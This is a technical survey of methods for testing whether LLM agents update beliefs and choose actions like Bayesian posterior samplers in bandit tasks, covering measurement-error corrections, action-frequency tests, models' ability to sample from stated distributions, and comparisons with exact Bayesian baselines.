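Researchers can't observe a model's belief exactly. They estimate it from a judge's reading or from the model's choices, and the errors in these estimates bias both tests. Suppose a reading happens to be too high. The next reading has a fresh error, so on average it will be lower, and the belief will appear to retreat. For a rational agent, the fitted slope therefore tends towards

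−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 0.05, the slope is about −0.06. Doubling the errors to 0.1 makes it −0.2. This is larger than any of the positive slopes He and colleagues found with step-by-step reasoning. Since independent errors push the slope downwards, they can't explain those positive slopes, and may have hidden some of the effect.

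Akke and colleagues correct the slope with an instrument, a variable that is correlated with the true belief but not with the error in measuring it. They use the belief from one step earlier:

corrected slope = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The reading bₜ₋₁ has its own error, which doesn't appear in the two later readings. The reading was also available before the change from bₜ to bₜ₊₁, so under the martingale property it can't predict that change. The numerator is therefore zero for a rational agent.

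Measurement errors also add 2σ² to the measured movement at every step. Akke and colleagues estimate this amount from successive changes, because a Bayesian's true changes are uncorrelated, while an unusually high reading makes one change too large and the next too small. An agent that really over-reacts and then corrects itself produces the same pattern, so subtracting the estimate probably also removes some real over-reaction.

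To check the method, they simulated 300 campaigns by an exact Bayesian agent and added noise to its beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the formula predicted, and the corrected slope was 0.002. The correction also reduced the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. However, the corrections assume that errors at different steps are independent. If a judge misread a model's favourite option for two or three steps in a row, the corrected slope would still be too low.

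### Over-reaction in simulated laboratory work

Akke and colleagues applied these tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model searched for the best candidate in a data set of experiments scientists had already run, such as combinations of ligand, solvent and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed three to ten experiments and a program looked up the results. The study used seven data sets, with 15 runs per condition. The prompt gave either the full chemical details, generic names with some chemical properties, or a disguised version that replaced the chemistry with unrelated words, such as car brands and trees.

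GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability each model assigned to each option being part of the best combination. This worked for six of the data sets. The slope was negative and the excess movement was positive at every step with all three kinds of prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models over-react to data and don't cling to their priors.

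An overconfident prior could produce the same signs. Suppose the true rates are uniform, but an agent starts, without justification, from Beta(9, 1) on half the arms and Beta(1, 9) on the other half. Its estimates start at 0.9 and 0.1, and after one real pull they average 0.864 and 0.136. The slope is −0.09, even though the agent follows Bayes' rule exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that miscalibrated priors caused most of the deviations in their coin-flip experiments, and flawed updates caused fewer of them.

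The disguised prompt makes this explanation less convincing for the laboratory tasks. The models over-reacted to a similar degree even though the prompt gave them no chemistry to hold mistaken beliefs about and the labels changed between runs. The pattern also continued after the first results arrived. It seems more likely that the models read too much into a few results, much like the agent that counts everything twice. However, the evidence covers only six data sets, and repeating the runs doesn't add new environments.

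Akke and colleagues also estimated beliefs from the models' actions, using the share of each batch that contained a given option, smoothed towards an even split. These estimates correlated with the judge's at 0.76 and also indicated over-reaction. But the share of a batch matches the agent's belief only if the agent chooses by posterior sampling, which is the hypothesis being tested. If a greedy agent's belief in an option fell from 0.51 to 0.49, its whole batch could switch to another option, and the method would record a large change in belief.

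The models responded strongly to data but explored little. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their proposals stayed closer to combinations already tried than those of every statistical method except one, which deliberately makes small changes to the best candidate. Telling them to explore made no difference. When an agent had a statistical tool and its prompt no longer included the earlier results, its preference for uncertain options rose to roughly that of a Thompson sampler. No set-up clearly beat the average statistical method at finding good candidates.

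The over-reaction here is compatible with the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, because a model could become more confident in an opinion while reasoning and still revise it too much when a result arrives.

### Checking an update against the model's own numbers

A researcher can also learn from a single update by asking the model for its prior and likelihoods, then comparing the posterior it states with the one those numbers imply. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a quantity called the information processing gap.

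The approach goes back to Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 described updating as a rule that turns input information (the prior and the likelihood) into output information. In his framework, the information lost by stating a posterior q works out as

loss = KL(q ‖ posterior implied by the stated prior and likelihood)

Suppose a model assigns arms A and B equal chances of being the better one. It then assigns a new result a probability of 0.6 if A is better and 0.3 if B is better. These numbers imply a posterior of 2/3 for A. If the model outputs 0.75 instead, the loss is about 0.016.

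*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) notes that the measure concerns coherence with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth. If the correct likelihoods in the example were 0.5 and 0.4, the correct posterior would be 5/9, or about 0.56. A model that ignored its own likelihoods and guessed 0.6 would then be less coherent but more accurate than one that used its likelihoods to compute 2/3.

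Chen and colleagues tested several ways for LLMs to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better performance on the final task than exact Bayesian computation did, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Forcing an agent to apply Bayes' rule to its own stated probabilities could therefore make it more coherent but less successful. Russo and Van Roy's regret bound still wouldn't apply to the agent, because the bound requires the correct prior and likelihood.

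*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two LLMs with people on judgements about men and women. Both models stated posteriors that were slightly but consistently lower than their own numbers implied. People's errors varied more.

### Does the stated belief drive the action?

*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far LLMs defer to users, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it states and doesn't assume that these probabilities correspond to anything inside the model. This definition is enough to test whether the model's statements are consistent, but a regret bound depends on the beliefs the agent acts on.

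Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's stated beliefs could be the ones that guide its decisions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Using separate conversations keeps the stated probability from influencing the decision, but Filbry and colleagues' Dutch books show that a model's beliefs are often inconsistent across conversations.

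The first test is sufficiency, which requires that the agent's action give no information about the truth beyond what its stated probability gives. In the bandit, suppose A is better in 70% of the histories after which the agent says that A has a 70% chance of being better. A posterior sampler acting on that belief picks A 70% of the time whether or not A is better. If the agent instead picks A in 80% of the cases where A is better and 50% of the cases where B is better, then A is the better arm 79% of the time when the agent picks A but only 48% of the time when it picks B, so its choices contain information that its stated belief lacks.

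Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at minimal and high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical data sets. All 16 combinations of model and data set failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted the patient's true condition with and without knowing the model's action. Knowing the action reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

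Some of this dependence may again be measurement error. If a model acts on a belief of 0.73 but reports 0.7, its actions will carry slightly more information than its report, even though the report is honest. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the dependence, but recalibration can't undo rounding or random error. Averaging several reports for each patient before running the test would help separate noise from a real difference between the beliefs the model reports and those it acts on.

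Their second test checks whether the model's choices shift consistently towards the actions that suit a positive diagnosis as its stated probabilities rise. The choices clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations. One combination, Llama on a data set about childhood fever, violated even the weak form of the condition, and the rest were compatible with it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked a version of the martingale property without simulating data. They asked the models for the probability of the condition, then for its probability given each possible value of an unknown patient attribute, and for the probability of each value. The average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the values, should equal the first answer. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the two decision tests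 didn't necessarily do well here. An agent can therefore act in line with its stated beliefs even when they are incoherent.

Asking a model to explain its decisions may not help much. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that models behave as if they weigh their options' attributes probabilistically, but have only limited ability to report which attributes drive their choices.

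The two decision tests cover a wide class of agents, and posterior samplers belong to it. In the framework of Yamin and colleagues, an agent chooses its action probabilities q to maximise

Σₐ qₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

where C is a convex function that allows for randomness in the choice. Set the utility to 1 for the best action and 0 for any other, and let C(q) be half the sum of the squared probabilities. The solution is to make each qₐ equal to the probability that a is the best action, which is posterior sampling. So a posterior sampler that reports its beliefs accurately should pass both tests. A greedy agent with accurate reports would also pass, because setting C to zero makes the agent always choose the action with the highest expected utility.

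## Do the agent's action frequencies match the posterior?

A greedy agent and a posterior sampler can have the same beliefs, report them accurately and pass every test described so far. They differ in how often they pick each arm when given the same history many times.

### Three policies with the same beliefs

In the running example, arm A has three successes and one failure, and arm B has one of each. The posteriors are Beta(4, 2) and Beta(2, 2). The density of A's success rate at x is 20x³(1 − x), and the probability that B's rate lies below x is 3x² − 2x³. So

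P(A is best | h) = ∫₀¹ 20x³(1 − x) × (3x² − 2x³) dx = 20 × (3/6 − 5/7 + 2/8) = 5/7

A posterior sampler picks A about 71% of the time. A greedy agent always picks A, because A's expected reward is 2/3 and B's is 1/2. The agent from the first section that imagines one reward per arm picks A whenever A's imagined pull succeeds and B's fails, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The two imagined results tie with probability 1/2, and the agent then picks A half the time by coin toss. It therefore picks A with probability 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12, or about 58%.

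For any two arms with predicted success rates p_A and p_B, this third agent picks A with probability 1/2 + (p_A − p_B)/2. The formula contains no measure of uncertainty, so the agent doesn't become more decisive as data accumulate.

| History | Posterior sampler picks A | Greedy agent | One imagined reward per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls yet | 50% | 50% (tie) | 50% |
| A has failed once, B is untried | 33% | 0% | 42% |
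| A: 3 successes, 1 failure; B: 1 and 1 | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| A: 39 successes, 19 failures; B: 19 and 19 | 95% | 100% | 58% |

All three agents compute the same posterior and make the same predictions, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them. Russo and Van Roy's regret proof applies only to the first agent, because only that agent chooses each action with a frequency equal to the action's posterior probability of being best.

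### Measuring action frequencies

A researcher can measure the difference directly:

1. Fix a history and compute each arm's probability of being best.
2. Give the agent that history in many separate calls and count its choices, or read the probabilities the model gives to each arm's label.
3. Repeat this for many histories, with probabilities of being best spread from near 0 to near 1.
4. Plot action frequency against the probability of being best.

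A posterior sampler's points lie on the diagonal. A greedy agent's points form roughly a step, at 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The points for the agent that imagines single rewards scatter around a line less steep than the diagonal.

With 100 calls at the running example's history, the standard error of the frequency is √(5/7 × 2/7 / 100), or about 0.045. The gap between 5/7 and 7/12 is 2.9 standard errors, so 100 calls will usually separate those two agents. Detecting a greedy agent takes far fewer calls, because a posterior sampler would pick A twenty times in a row only about once in 800 attempts.

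Calling the agent repeatedly on the same history shows whether its answer varies. A deterministic agent can pass a test that makes only one call on each of many histories and groups the histories by A's probability of being best. It could pick A at 71% of the histories where that probability is 5/7 and B at the rest, yet always give the same answer when a history is repeated.

A point off the diagonal doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs or its sampling went wrong. In the running example, an agent that samples faithfully picks A 78% of the time if it starts from the pessimistic prior Beta(1, 9) on both arms, and 80% of the time if it counts every result twice. Both look like mild greed, and with 100 calls, both rates are within two standard errors of 71%.

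On the other hand, action frequencies can distinguish two agents that make the same predictions. As an earlier section showed, the agent that counts everything twice makes the same predictions as a correct Bayesian with the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2). That Bayesian would pick A 73% of the time if it sampled from its posterior, compared with 80% for the double counter. About 330 calls would usually be enough to detect the difference.

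### Temperature, reasoning, position and independence

The temperature setting, T, controls how random a model's output is. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model gives A a probability of 5/7 at temperature 1, the agent picks A 86% of the time at temperature 0.5, 61% at temperature 2 and always at temperature 0. So a result from this test applies only to the model at the settings tested. An agent at temperature 0 can't be a posterior sampler at any history where doubt remains, unless randomness comes from somewhere else.

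Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this makes token probabilities misleading. By the time the model reaches its answer, the reasoning has usually settled on an arm, so the next token has a probability close to 0 or 1. The action frequency is an average over everything the model might have written:

P(a | h) = Σ over reasoning r of P(r | h) × P(a | h, r)

The practical way to estimate this is to run the whole process many times. Token probabilities also fail when two actions begin with the same token, such as "move left" and "move right", an example from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026).

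The plot should show each order and labelling separately, because biases towards a position or a label can cancel out in an average. If a model doubled the odds of whichever arm the prompt lists first, it would pick A in the running example 83% of the time when A comes first and 56% when A comes second. The average, 69%, would look like a good match to 71%. The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to pick "up". After the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models tended to pick "left" and "right".

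The draws must also be independent from one round to the next, given the history. An LLM that sees its earlier choices may adjust later ones to make the sequence look random, for example by picking B because it has just picked A several times. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits one at a time, with all its earlier digits listed in the prompt, the overall frequencies were fairly even, but the model tended to avoid digits it had just used. When it produced the whole list in one reply, the digits sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten.

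A researcher can test whether a bandit agent tends to stick to an old guess by comparing histories with the same counts but a different last arm. If the agent normally keeps notes, the histories must include them, because removing them would hide any such tendency.

### Checking over environments drawn from the prior

The frequency plot needs an exact probability of being best for each history. Another version of the test avoids that calculation. Draw an environment from the prior, let the agent build up a history in it, and record its next action together with the arm that is truly best. For a posterior sampler, the pair (history, action taken) has the same distribution as the pair (history, best action). It follows that

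E[f(h, Aₜ)] = E[f(h, A*)] for every function f

since both actions have the same probabilities given h. The researcher needs to know only which arm is best in each simulated environment, and the computer that generated the environment has that information.

The table shows how often each combination of result and arm occurs when both arms have uniform priors and the history is the shortest possible, a single pull of arm A.

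| Result of the pull, and arm | Arm is best | Sampler picks it | Greedy agent | One imagined reward per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, A | 33% | 33% | 50% | 29% |
| Success, B | 17% | 17% | 0% | 21% |
| Failure, A | 17% | 17% | 0% | 21% |
| Failure, B | 33% | 33% | 50% | 29% |

The function f has to depend on the history as well as the action. Each arm is best in half of the environments, and all three agents pick each arm half of the time, so all three would pass a test that compared only those totals. A better f indicates whether the arm has the higher predicted rate. The best arm has the higher predicted rate in 2/3 of cases, and so does the arm the sampler picks. For the other two agents, the proportions are 1 and 7/12. Even with this f, reliably detecting the agent that imagines single rewards takes about 500 environments.

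Statisticians use the same idea to check software. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a general procedure for algorithms that generate posterior samples. If the algorithm is correct, the true parameter and a posterior sample are interchangeable, given the data. Among 99 posterior samples and the true value, the true value is therefore equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. We see an LLM agent's action but not the success rates it drew, so we can't compute the ranks, but we can still compare pairs. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasises that the check's sensitivity depends on the quantities compared, and the totals in the bandit are a simple example of a bad choice.

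As in the tests of belief changes, the average has to be taken over environments drawn from the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the same point about Bayesian inference in general. Most bandit experiments on LLMs use one fixed set of success rates, such as 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for the rest. If the agent is told only that the rates are unknown, a perfect posterior sampler with uniform priors would fail the check on those environments.

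A fixed set of rates can still define a prior if the researcher shuffles which arm is best and tells the agent both rates. The exact posterior is then easy to calculate, because each success multiplies an arm's odds of being best by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. In the running example, arm A's odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

### Why accuracy is the wrong score

Many studies count how often an agent picks the best arm. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*, for example, reports this as the target-arm rate. By that measure, a greedy agent beats a posterior sampler in the running example. The greedy agent always picks A, which is best with probability 5/7, or 35/49. The sampler picks A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7, so it picks the best arm with probability (5/7)² + (2/7)² = 29/49.

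The average squared error is a better score. It is the squared difference between the agent's probability of picking A and the correct answer (1 if A is best, 0 if it isn't), averaged over environments. This score is lowest when the agent's probability equals the posterior probability that A is best.

| Policy | Picks the best arm | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampler | 59% | 0.204 |
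| Greedy agent | 71% | 0.286 |
| One imagined reward per arm | 54% | 0.221 |

*Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that a posterior sampler makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy, where a mistake means choosing a suboptimal arm. The theorem assumes that the arms are independent and that each changes only when the agent pulls it.

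The factor of two is easy to see for one round. If the more promising of two arms has probability p of being best, the greedy agent errs with probability 1 − p and the sampler with probability 2p(1 − p). The ratio is 2p, which can't exceed 2 and is 10/7 in the running example. The hard part of the proof is extending this bound to whole runs, where different policies reach different histories. An LLM agent that made three times as many mistakes as some other policy, on average over the prior, therefore would not be a posterior sampler. An agent that made very few mistakes could be either a sampler with plenty of data or a lucky greedy agent.

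### What studies of exploration have measured

Researchers have mostly looked at whole runs instead of single histories. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits with up to five arms. In their main bandit, one arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. Total reward over 100 rounds was too noisy to separate good agents from bad ones, so they used two other statistics.

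A run has a suffix failure at round t if the agent never picks the best arm from round t to the end. The minimum action frequency is the share of rounds in which the agent picked its least-used arm. This share times the number of arms ranges from 0, if the agent never picked some arm, to 1, if it picked all arms equally often. A good agent should have few suffix failures and a minimum action frequency that falls over time.

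| Agent, 100 rounds | Suffix failures from round 50 | Minimum action frequency × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, returns probabilities for the arms | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, best prompt, temperature 0 | 0% | 0.33 |

The last four rows have only ten runs each, so 50% means five runs. But in a longer experiment with 500 rounds and 20 runs, the basic prompt led to suffix failures more than 60% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1 didn't make GPT-4 explore. Asking it for probabilities and letting the program draw the arm removed the suffix failures, but the agent then spread its choices too evenly and earned less. So GPT-4 had trouble even when it didn't have to sample the arm itself.

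The best prompt hinted that the agent should explore, summarised each arm's record and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that this agent behaved much like Thompson sampling over whole runs. At a single history it can't have done, because it ran at temperature 0. The baseline they call UCB (upper confidence bound) shows how this can happen. It adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms with few pulls, and picks the highest total. It explores well and has suffix failures in only 2% of runs without any sampling from a posterior. These statistics can reveal an agent that fails to explore, but a good result doesn't establish the matching that the regret bound needs. (*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* also uses both statistics, and reports that the temperature of its sampling model strongly affects them.)

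A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to the frequency test. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave 50 histories of 30 rounds each to GPT-3.5 and recorded how often it picked the arm with the best average so far. This rate depended heavily on how the histories were generated, even for the standard algorithms. UCB picked the leading arm 84% of the time after random pulls but 55% after histories from Thompson sampling. The researchers concluded that these rates make it hard to say whether an agent is too greedy. Comparing the agent's choices on each history with the posterior probability that each arm is best would remove much of this difficulty, because that probability already accounts for how many pulls each arm has had.

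No published study seems to have run this test in full on a current LLM agent. A full test would either plot frequencies from repeated calls over many histories or compare pairs over environments drawn from a known prior. The existing evidence comes from experiments that cover parts of the problem.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured what share of the arms an agent tries. They tested three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 model on 64 bandits over 50 rounds. With ten arms and written reasoning, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty arms, even the largest model tried only 45%. The models stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds. A posterior sampler can also leave some arms untried if it soon finds one that is very likely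 the best, so it would be fairer to compare the models' coverage with a posterior sampler's than with 100%. Still, stopping early after trying a quarter of the arms looks much more like greedy choice than posterior sampling.

The smallest model also copied its history. When one action appeared there many times, the model picked that action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but was greedy instead. On a frequency plot, the copying agent's points would follow the number of pulls and depend little on the probability of being best.

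Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to calculate UCB's values and act on them. The model identified the right arm in its reasoning 87% of the time. In those cases, it picked that arm only 21% of the time and the best arm among those already tried 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) UCB's choice is deterministic, so a failure to generate randomness can't explain why the model usually didn't pick the arm it had identified.

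*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* adds evidence on temperature from later models. When two arms each paid 25% of the time, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 at temperature 0 switched arms after only 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. A posterior sampler with uniform priors would switch with probability 2/3 after a failure on its first pull. It would switch less often later, but with two equally good arms it would normally remain unsure for a long time which was better.

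Raising the temperature to 2 and removing the limit on unlikely tokens made Gemini explore more, but not as a posterior sampler would. With arms that gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time, its share of pulls on the better arm fell from 98% to 65%, and it switched away after almost a third of its successes. A posterior sampler explores less as evidence accumulates, but the randomness added by temperature doesn't depend on the evidence unless the model's own probabilities already reflect its uncertainty.

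### Can language models draw from a stated distribution?

An agent could in principle calculate that A has a 5/7 chance of being best and then pick A with that probability. This requires the model to sample from a distribution it has just stated. Several studies have tested this ability separately by telling the model which distribution to use.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, ran a version of the frequency test with coin flips. They asked four models for a 0 or a 1 with a stated probability, from 0% to 100% in steps of one point, and made 100 separate calls for each value. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was about 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and about 12 points when it gave both probabilities. A perfect sampler would show a gap of about 3 points from chance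 alone. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Llama was nevertheless good at judging whether a set of flips from a computer's random number generator came from a given coin, so it could recognize distributions that it couldn't sample from accurately.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions with 1,000 draws each. When every draw was a separate call, ten of the models failed on all 15 distributions, and the other passed only on a coin with a 70% chance of a 1, which is close to the 5/7 in the running example. On this coin, six models missed the 70% by 31 or 32 points according to the study's distance measure. They probably answered 1 almost every time, which would give a gap of about 30 points, plus some noise from the random sample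 used for comparison. A model like this that had to pick A with probability 5/7 would pick it almost every time, as a greedy agent would.

The models did somewhat better when a single reply contained all 1,000 draws, and the best one passed for 40% of the distributions. Each model then had its earlier draws in context and could compensate for them. This doesn't help an agent, which must pick one arm at a time from a posterior that changes after every pull.

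Gu and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit such a failure. They told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker who always targets the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, but 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In separate tests on Qwen3 models, no temperature between 0 and 10 made the models sample correctly, and very high temperatures mostly produced answers that the program couldn't read.

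They also found that the models can do the arithmetic of sampling but can't produce the randomness. When the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more turned it into correct draws from a uniform or a normal distribution. Larger models could also handle unequal probabilities, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for four directions. But when the models had to choose their own starting number for a random number generator, they picked certain numbers more often than others.

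Rejection sampling gives similar results. Xiao and colleagues tested a version in which a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to accept the result or ask for another flip. This cut Llama's gap, averaged over four wordings, from about 20 points to 6. To get a 1 with probability 0.7, for example, the model should accept every 1 and accept a 0 with probability 3/7. Half of its decisions then need no randomness, which probably explains some of the improvement.

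These results don't rule out that a model could sample from the posterior without first stating a distribution. The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues works this way, because the program draws the action from the network's output. A general-purpose model might do something similar when it answers without reasoning, but there is some evidence against this. Gu and colleagues asked two models for a uniform random digit and read the probabilities of the first token. Qwen3 8B put 66% on a single digit and OLMo 3 7B put 69%. Before post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, both models gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Post-training may therefore damage an ability that pretraining had partly supplied, although two small models are thin evidence.

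### A method that presupposes posterior sampling

Some research takes posterior sampling for granted and uses it to measure something else. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, wanted to recover GPT-4's priors. Their method for coins has a loop of three steps:

1. Show the model the results of ten flips.
2. Ask how many heads it expects in 100 further flips, and treat the answer as its estimate of the coin's rate.
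3. Simulate ten new flips at that rate, and return to step 1 with the new results.

If each answer is a draw from the posterior, the loop is a Gibbs sampler, a standard algorithm that alternates between drawing a parameter given the data and drawing data given the parameter. After enough rounds, the answers would then follow the prior. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1, which they chose to fit the idea of posterior sampling. Most of the final answers were close to 0 or 1. If these answers reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior favors coins that almost always land on the same side. Earlier experiments with people had produced a similar distribution.

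Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model repeats the share of heads it has seen. Three heads in ten flips gives an estimate of 0.3, the next ten flips are drawn with a 0.3 chance of heads, and so on. Eventually a set of ten flips contains only heads or only tails, and the chain can never leave that state. A chain that starts from three heads ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. The result looks like a prior with two peaks, even though the model never sampled from a posterior.

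Under this explanation, the end of the chain depends on where it started. With a Gibbs sampler, that dependence would fade. Cui and Yu varied the starting point and found that GPT-4o mini's final answers followed it closely, as expected if the model repeats the observed share. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, the final distribution was the same from every starting point. On a second task, about life expectancy, the starting point did not affect the final distribution for any of the models. Cui and Yu take this as a sign that the models were making random draws.

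That inference seems too generous. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior always reported its posterior mean, (heads + 1)/12, so that all the randomness came from the simulated flips. Its answers would also stop depending on the starting point, because the prior keeps pulling them back towards 1/2. They would settle around 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.22, while the true prior has one of 0.29, so the method would produce a prior that is too narrow. Independence from the starting point is therefore only weak evidence for posterior sampling, though dependence on it is good evidence against. A more direct test would be to show the model the same ten flips a hundred times. If it gives the same estimate every time, its answers aren't draws from a posterior with any uncertainty left.

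## How close does the agent come to an exact Bayesian calculation?

Iterated in-context learning is a method for estimating a model's prior from its answers. A researcher can instead choose a prior, generate environments from it, and compare the agent's answers with the posterior from Bayes' rule. This comparison can reveal faults that the coherence tests miss, such as a wrong prior.

### Building an exact baseline

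The researcher first chooses a list or range of possible environments (the hypothesis space), a prior over them, and a likelihood for each observation. The test then runs like this:

1. Draw an environment from the prior.
2. Let the agent act in it and record the history.
3. After every step, compute the exact posterior or the prediction that follows from it.
4. Get the same quantity from the agent and record the difference.
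5. Repeat with many environments and average the differences separately for each step.

For the two-armed bandit with uniform priors, step 3 only requires counting successes and failures. For a finite list of environments, a program multiplies each environment's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products.

Averaging the errors separately for each step helps to identify the fault, because a wrong prior causes errors before any data arrive and a wrong likelihood causes them only afterwards. Comparing predictions after many different histories also tests how certain the agent is, which its next prediction alone doesn't reveal. If a model's predictions for an arm are right after every possible history, it gives every sequence of results the right probability, and by de Finetti's theorem only one prior is compatible with those probabilities.

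KL divergence and total variation distance can both measure how far the model's prediction is from the exact one. Some studies instead report the entropy error, the difference between the two predictions' entropies, but this measure can miss large mistakes. If arm A's correct success probability is 2/3 and the model predicts 1/3, the two predictions have the same entropy, so the entropy error is zero. The total variation distance, however, is 1/3, and the KL divergence is 0.23 nats.

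The researcher also has to decide whose history to use for the exact calculation. Filbry and colleagues use both a passive oracle, which applies Bayes' rule to the history the agent collected, and an active oracle, which collects its own. In the earlier bandit with one known arm, for example, the greedy agent never tries the other arm, but it agrees with the passive oracle at every step. Only a comparison with the active oracle would show that the greedy agent is losing reward.

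### Where the agent gets its prior

The meaning of a mismatch depends on how the agent could have known the prior.

| Source of the prior | Baseline | What a mismatch can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states it | Posterior from the stated prior | The agent ignored the statement, didn't believe it, or miscalculated |
| The agent learned it in training | Posterior from the training distribution | Training fell short of its optimum, or the test environments come from a different distribution |
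| Unknown, so the tester guesses | Posterior from the guessed prior | The agent updates badly, or updates well from a different prior |

Suppose a network is trained on arms with uniformly distributed success rates and tested on arms whose success rates are drawn from Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 90%. If perfectly trained, the network predicts a success probability of 1/2 for an untried arm, which is correct for the training distribution but far too low for the test. The regret bound for posterior sampling assumes that the test environments are drawn from the agent's prior, so it doesn't cover this network, even though the network's Bayesian calculation is exact.

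If the prior is unknown, a tester can estimate it from some of the model's predictions and check it against others. Say a model gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the first flip of a coin and 0.80 after one head. If its prior is a Beta distribution, those two numbers imply Beta(1.4, 0.6). The model should then predict 0.85 after two heads and 0.47 after a single tail. If it does, its updates are coherent and only its prior differs from the tester's. A more flexible family of priors would be harder to rule out, because it could fit some genuine updating errors too. (The analysis of Qwen2.5 described earlier reduced this risk by comparing the predictions with a non-Bayesian rule as well.)

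### Networks trained on tasks with exact answers

The closest matches to exact Bayesian predictions come from small networks that learned the prior in training. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and used new parameters drawn from a prior. On the prediction tasks, the trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones.

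The bandit networks learned to maximise discounted reward, so their target was the Bayes-optimal policy, not posterior sampling. In these bandits, the optimal policy calculates a Gittins index from each arm's own record and pulls the arm with the highest index. More than one policy can be optimal, so Mikulik and colleagues compared the networks with the optimal policy by total reward instead of action probabilities, and found that the rewards were nearly equal. This is good evidence that training can produce near-optimal Bayesian decisions. However, the optimal policy does not sample from a posterior, so a network that reached it would fail the frequency test in the previous section.

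They also trained a second network to translate between the recurrent network's internal state and the exact agent's record of the evidence. Translation into the exact agent's record worked well, but the reverse was sometimes inaccurate, probably because the recurrent network kept details that the exact agent discards, such as the order of heads and tails. However, states from untrained bandit networks also translated well, so finding the posterior inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

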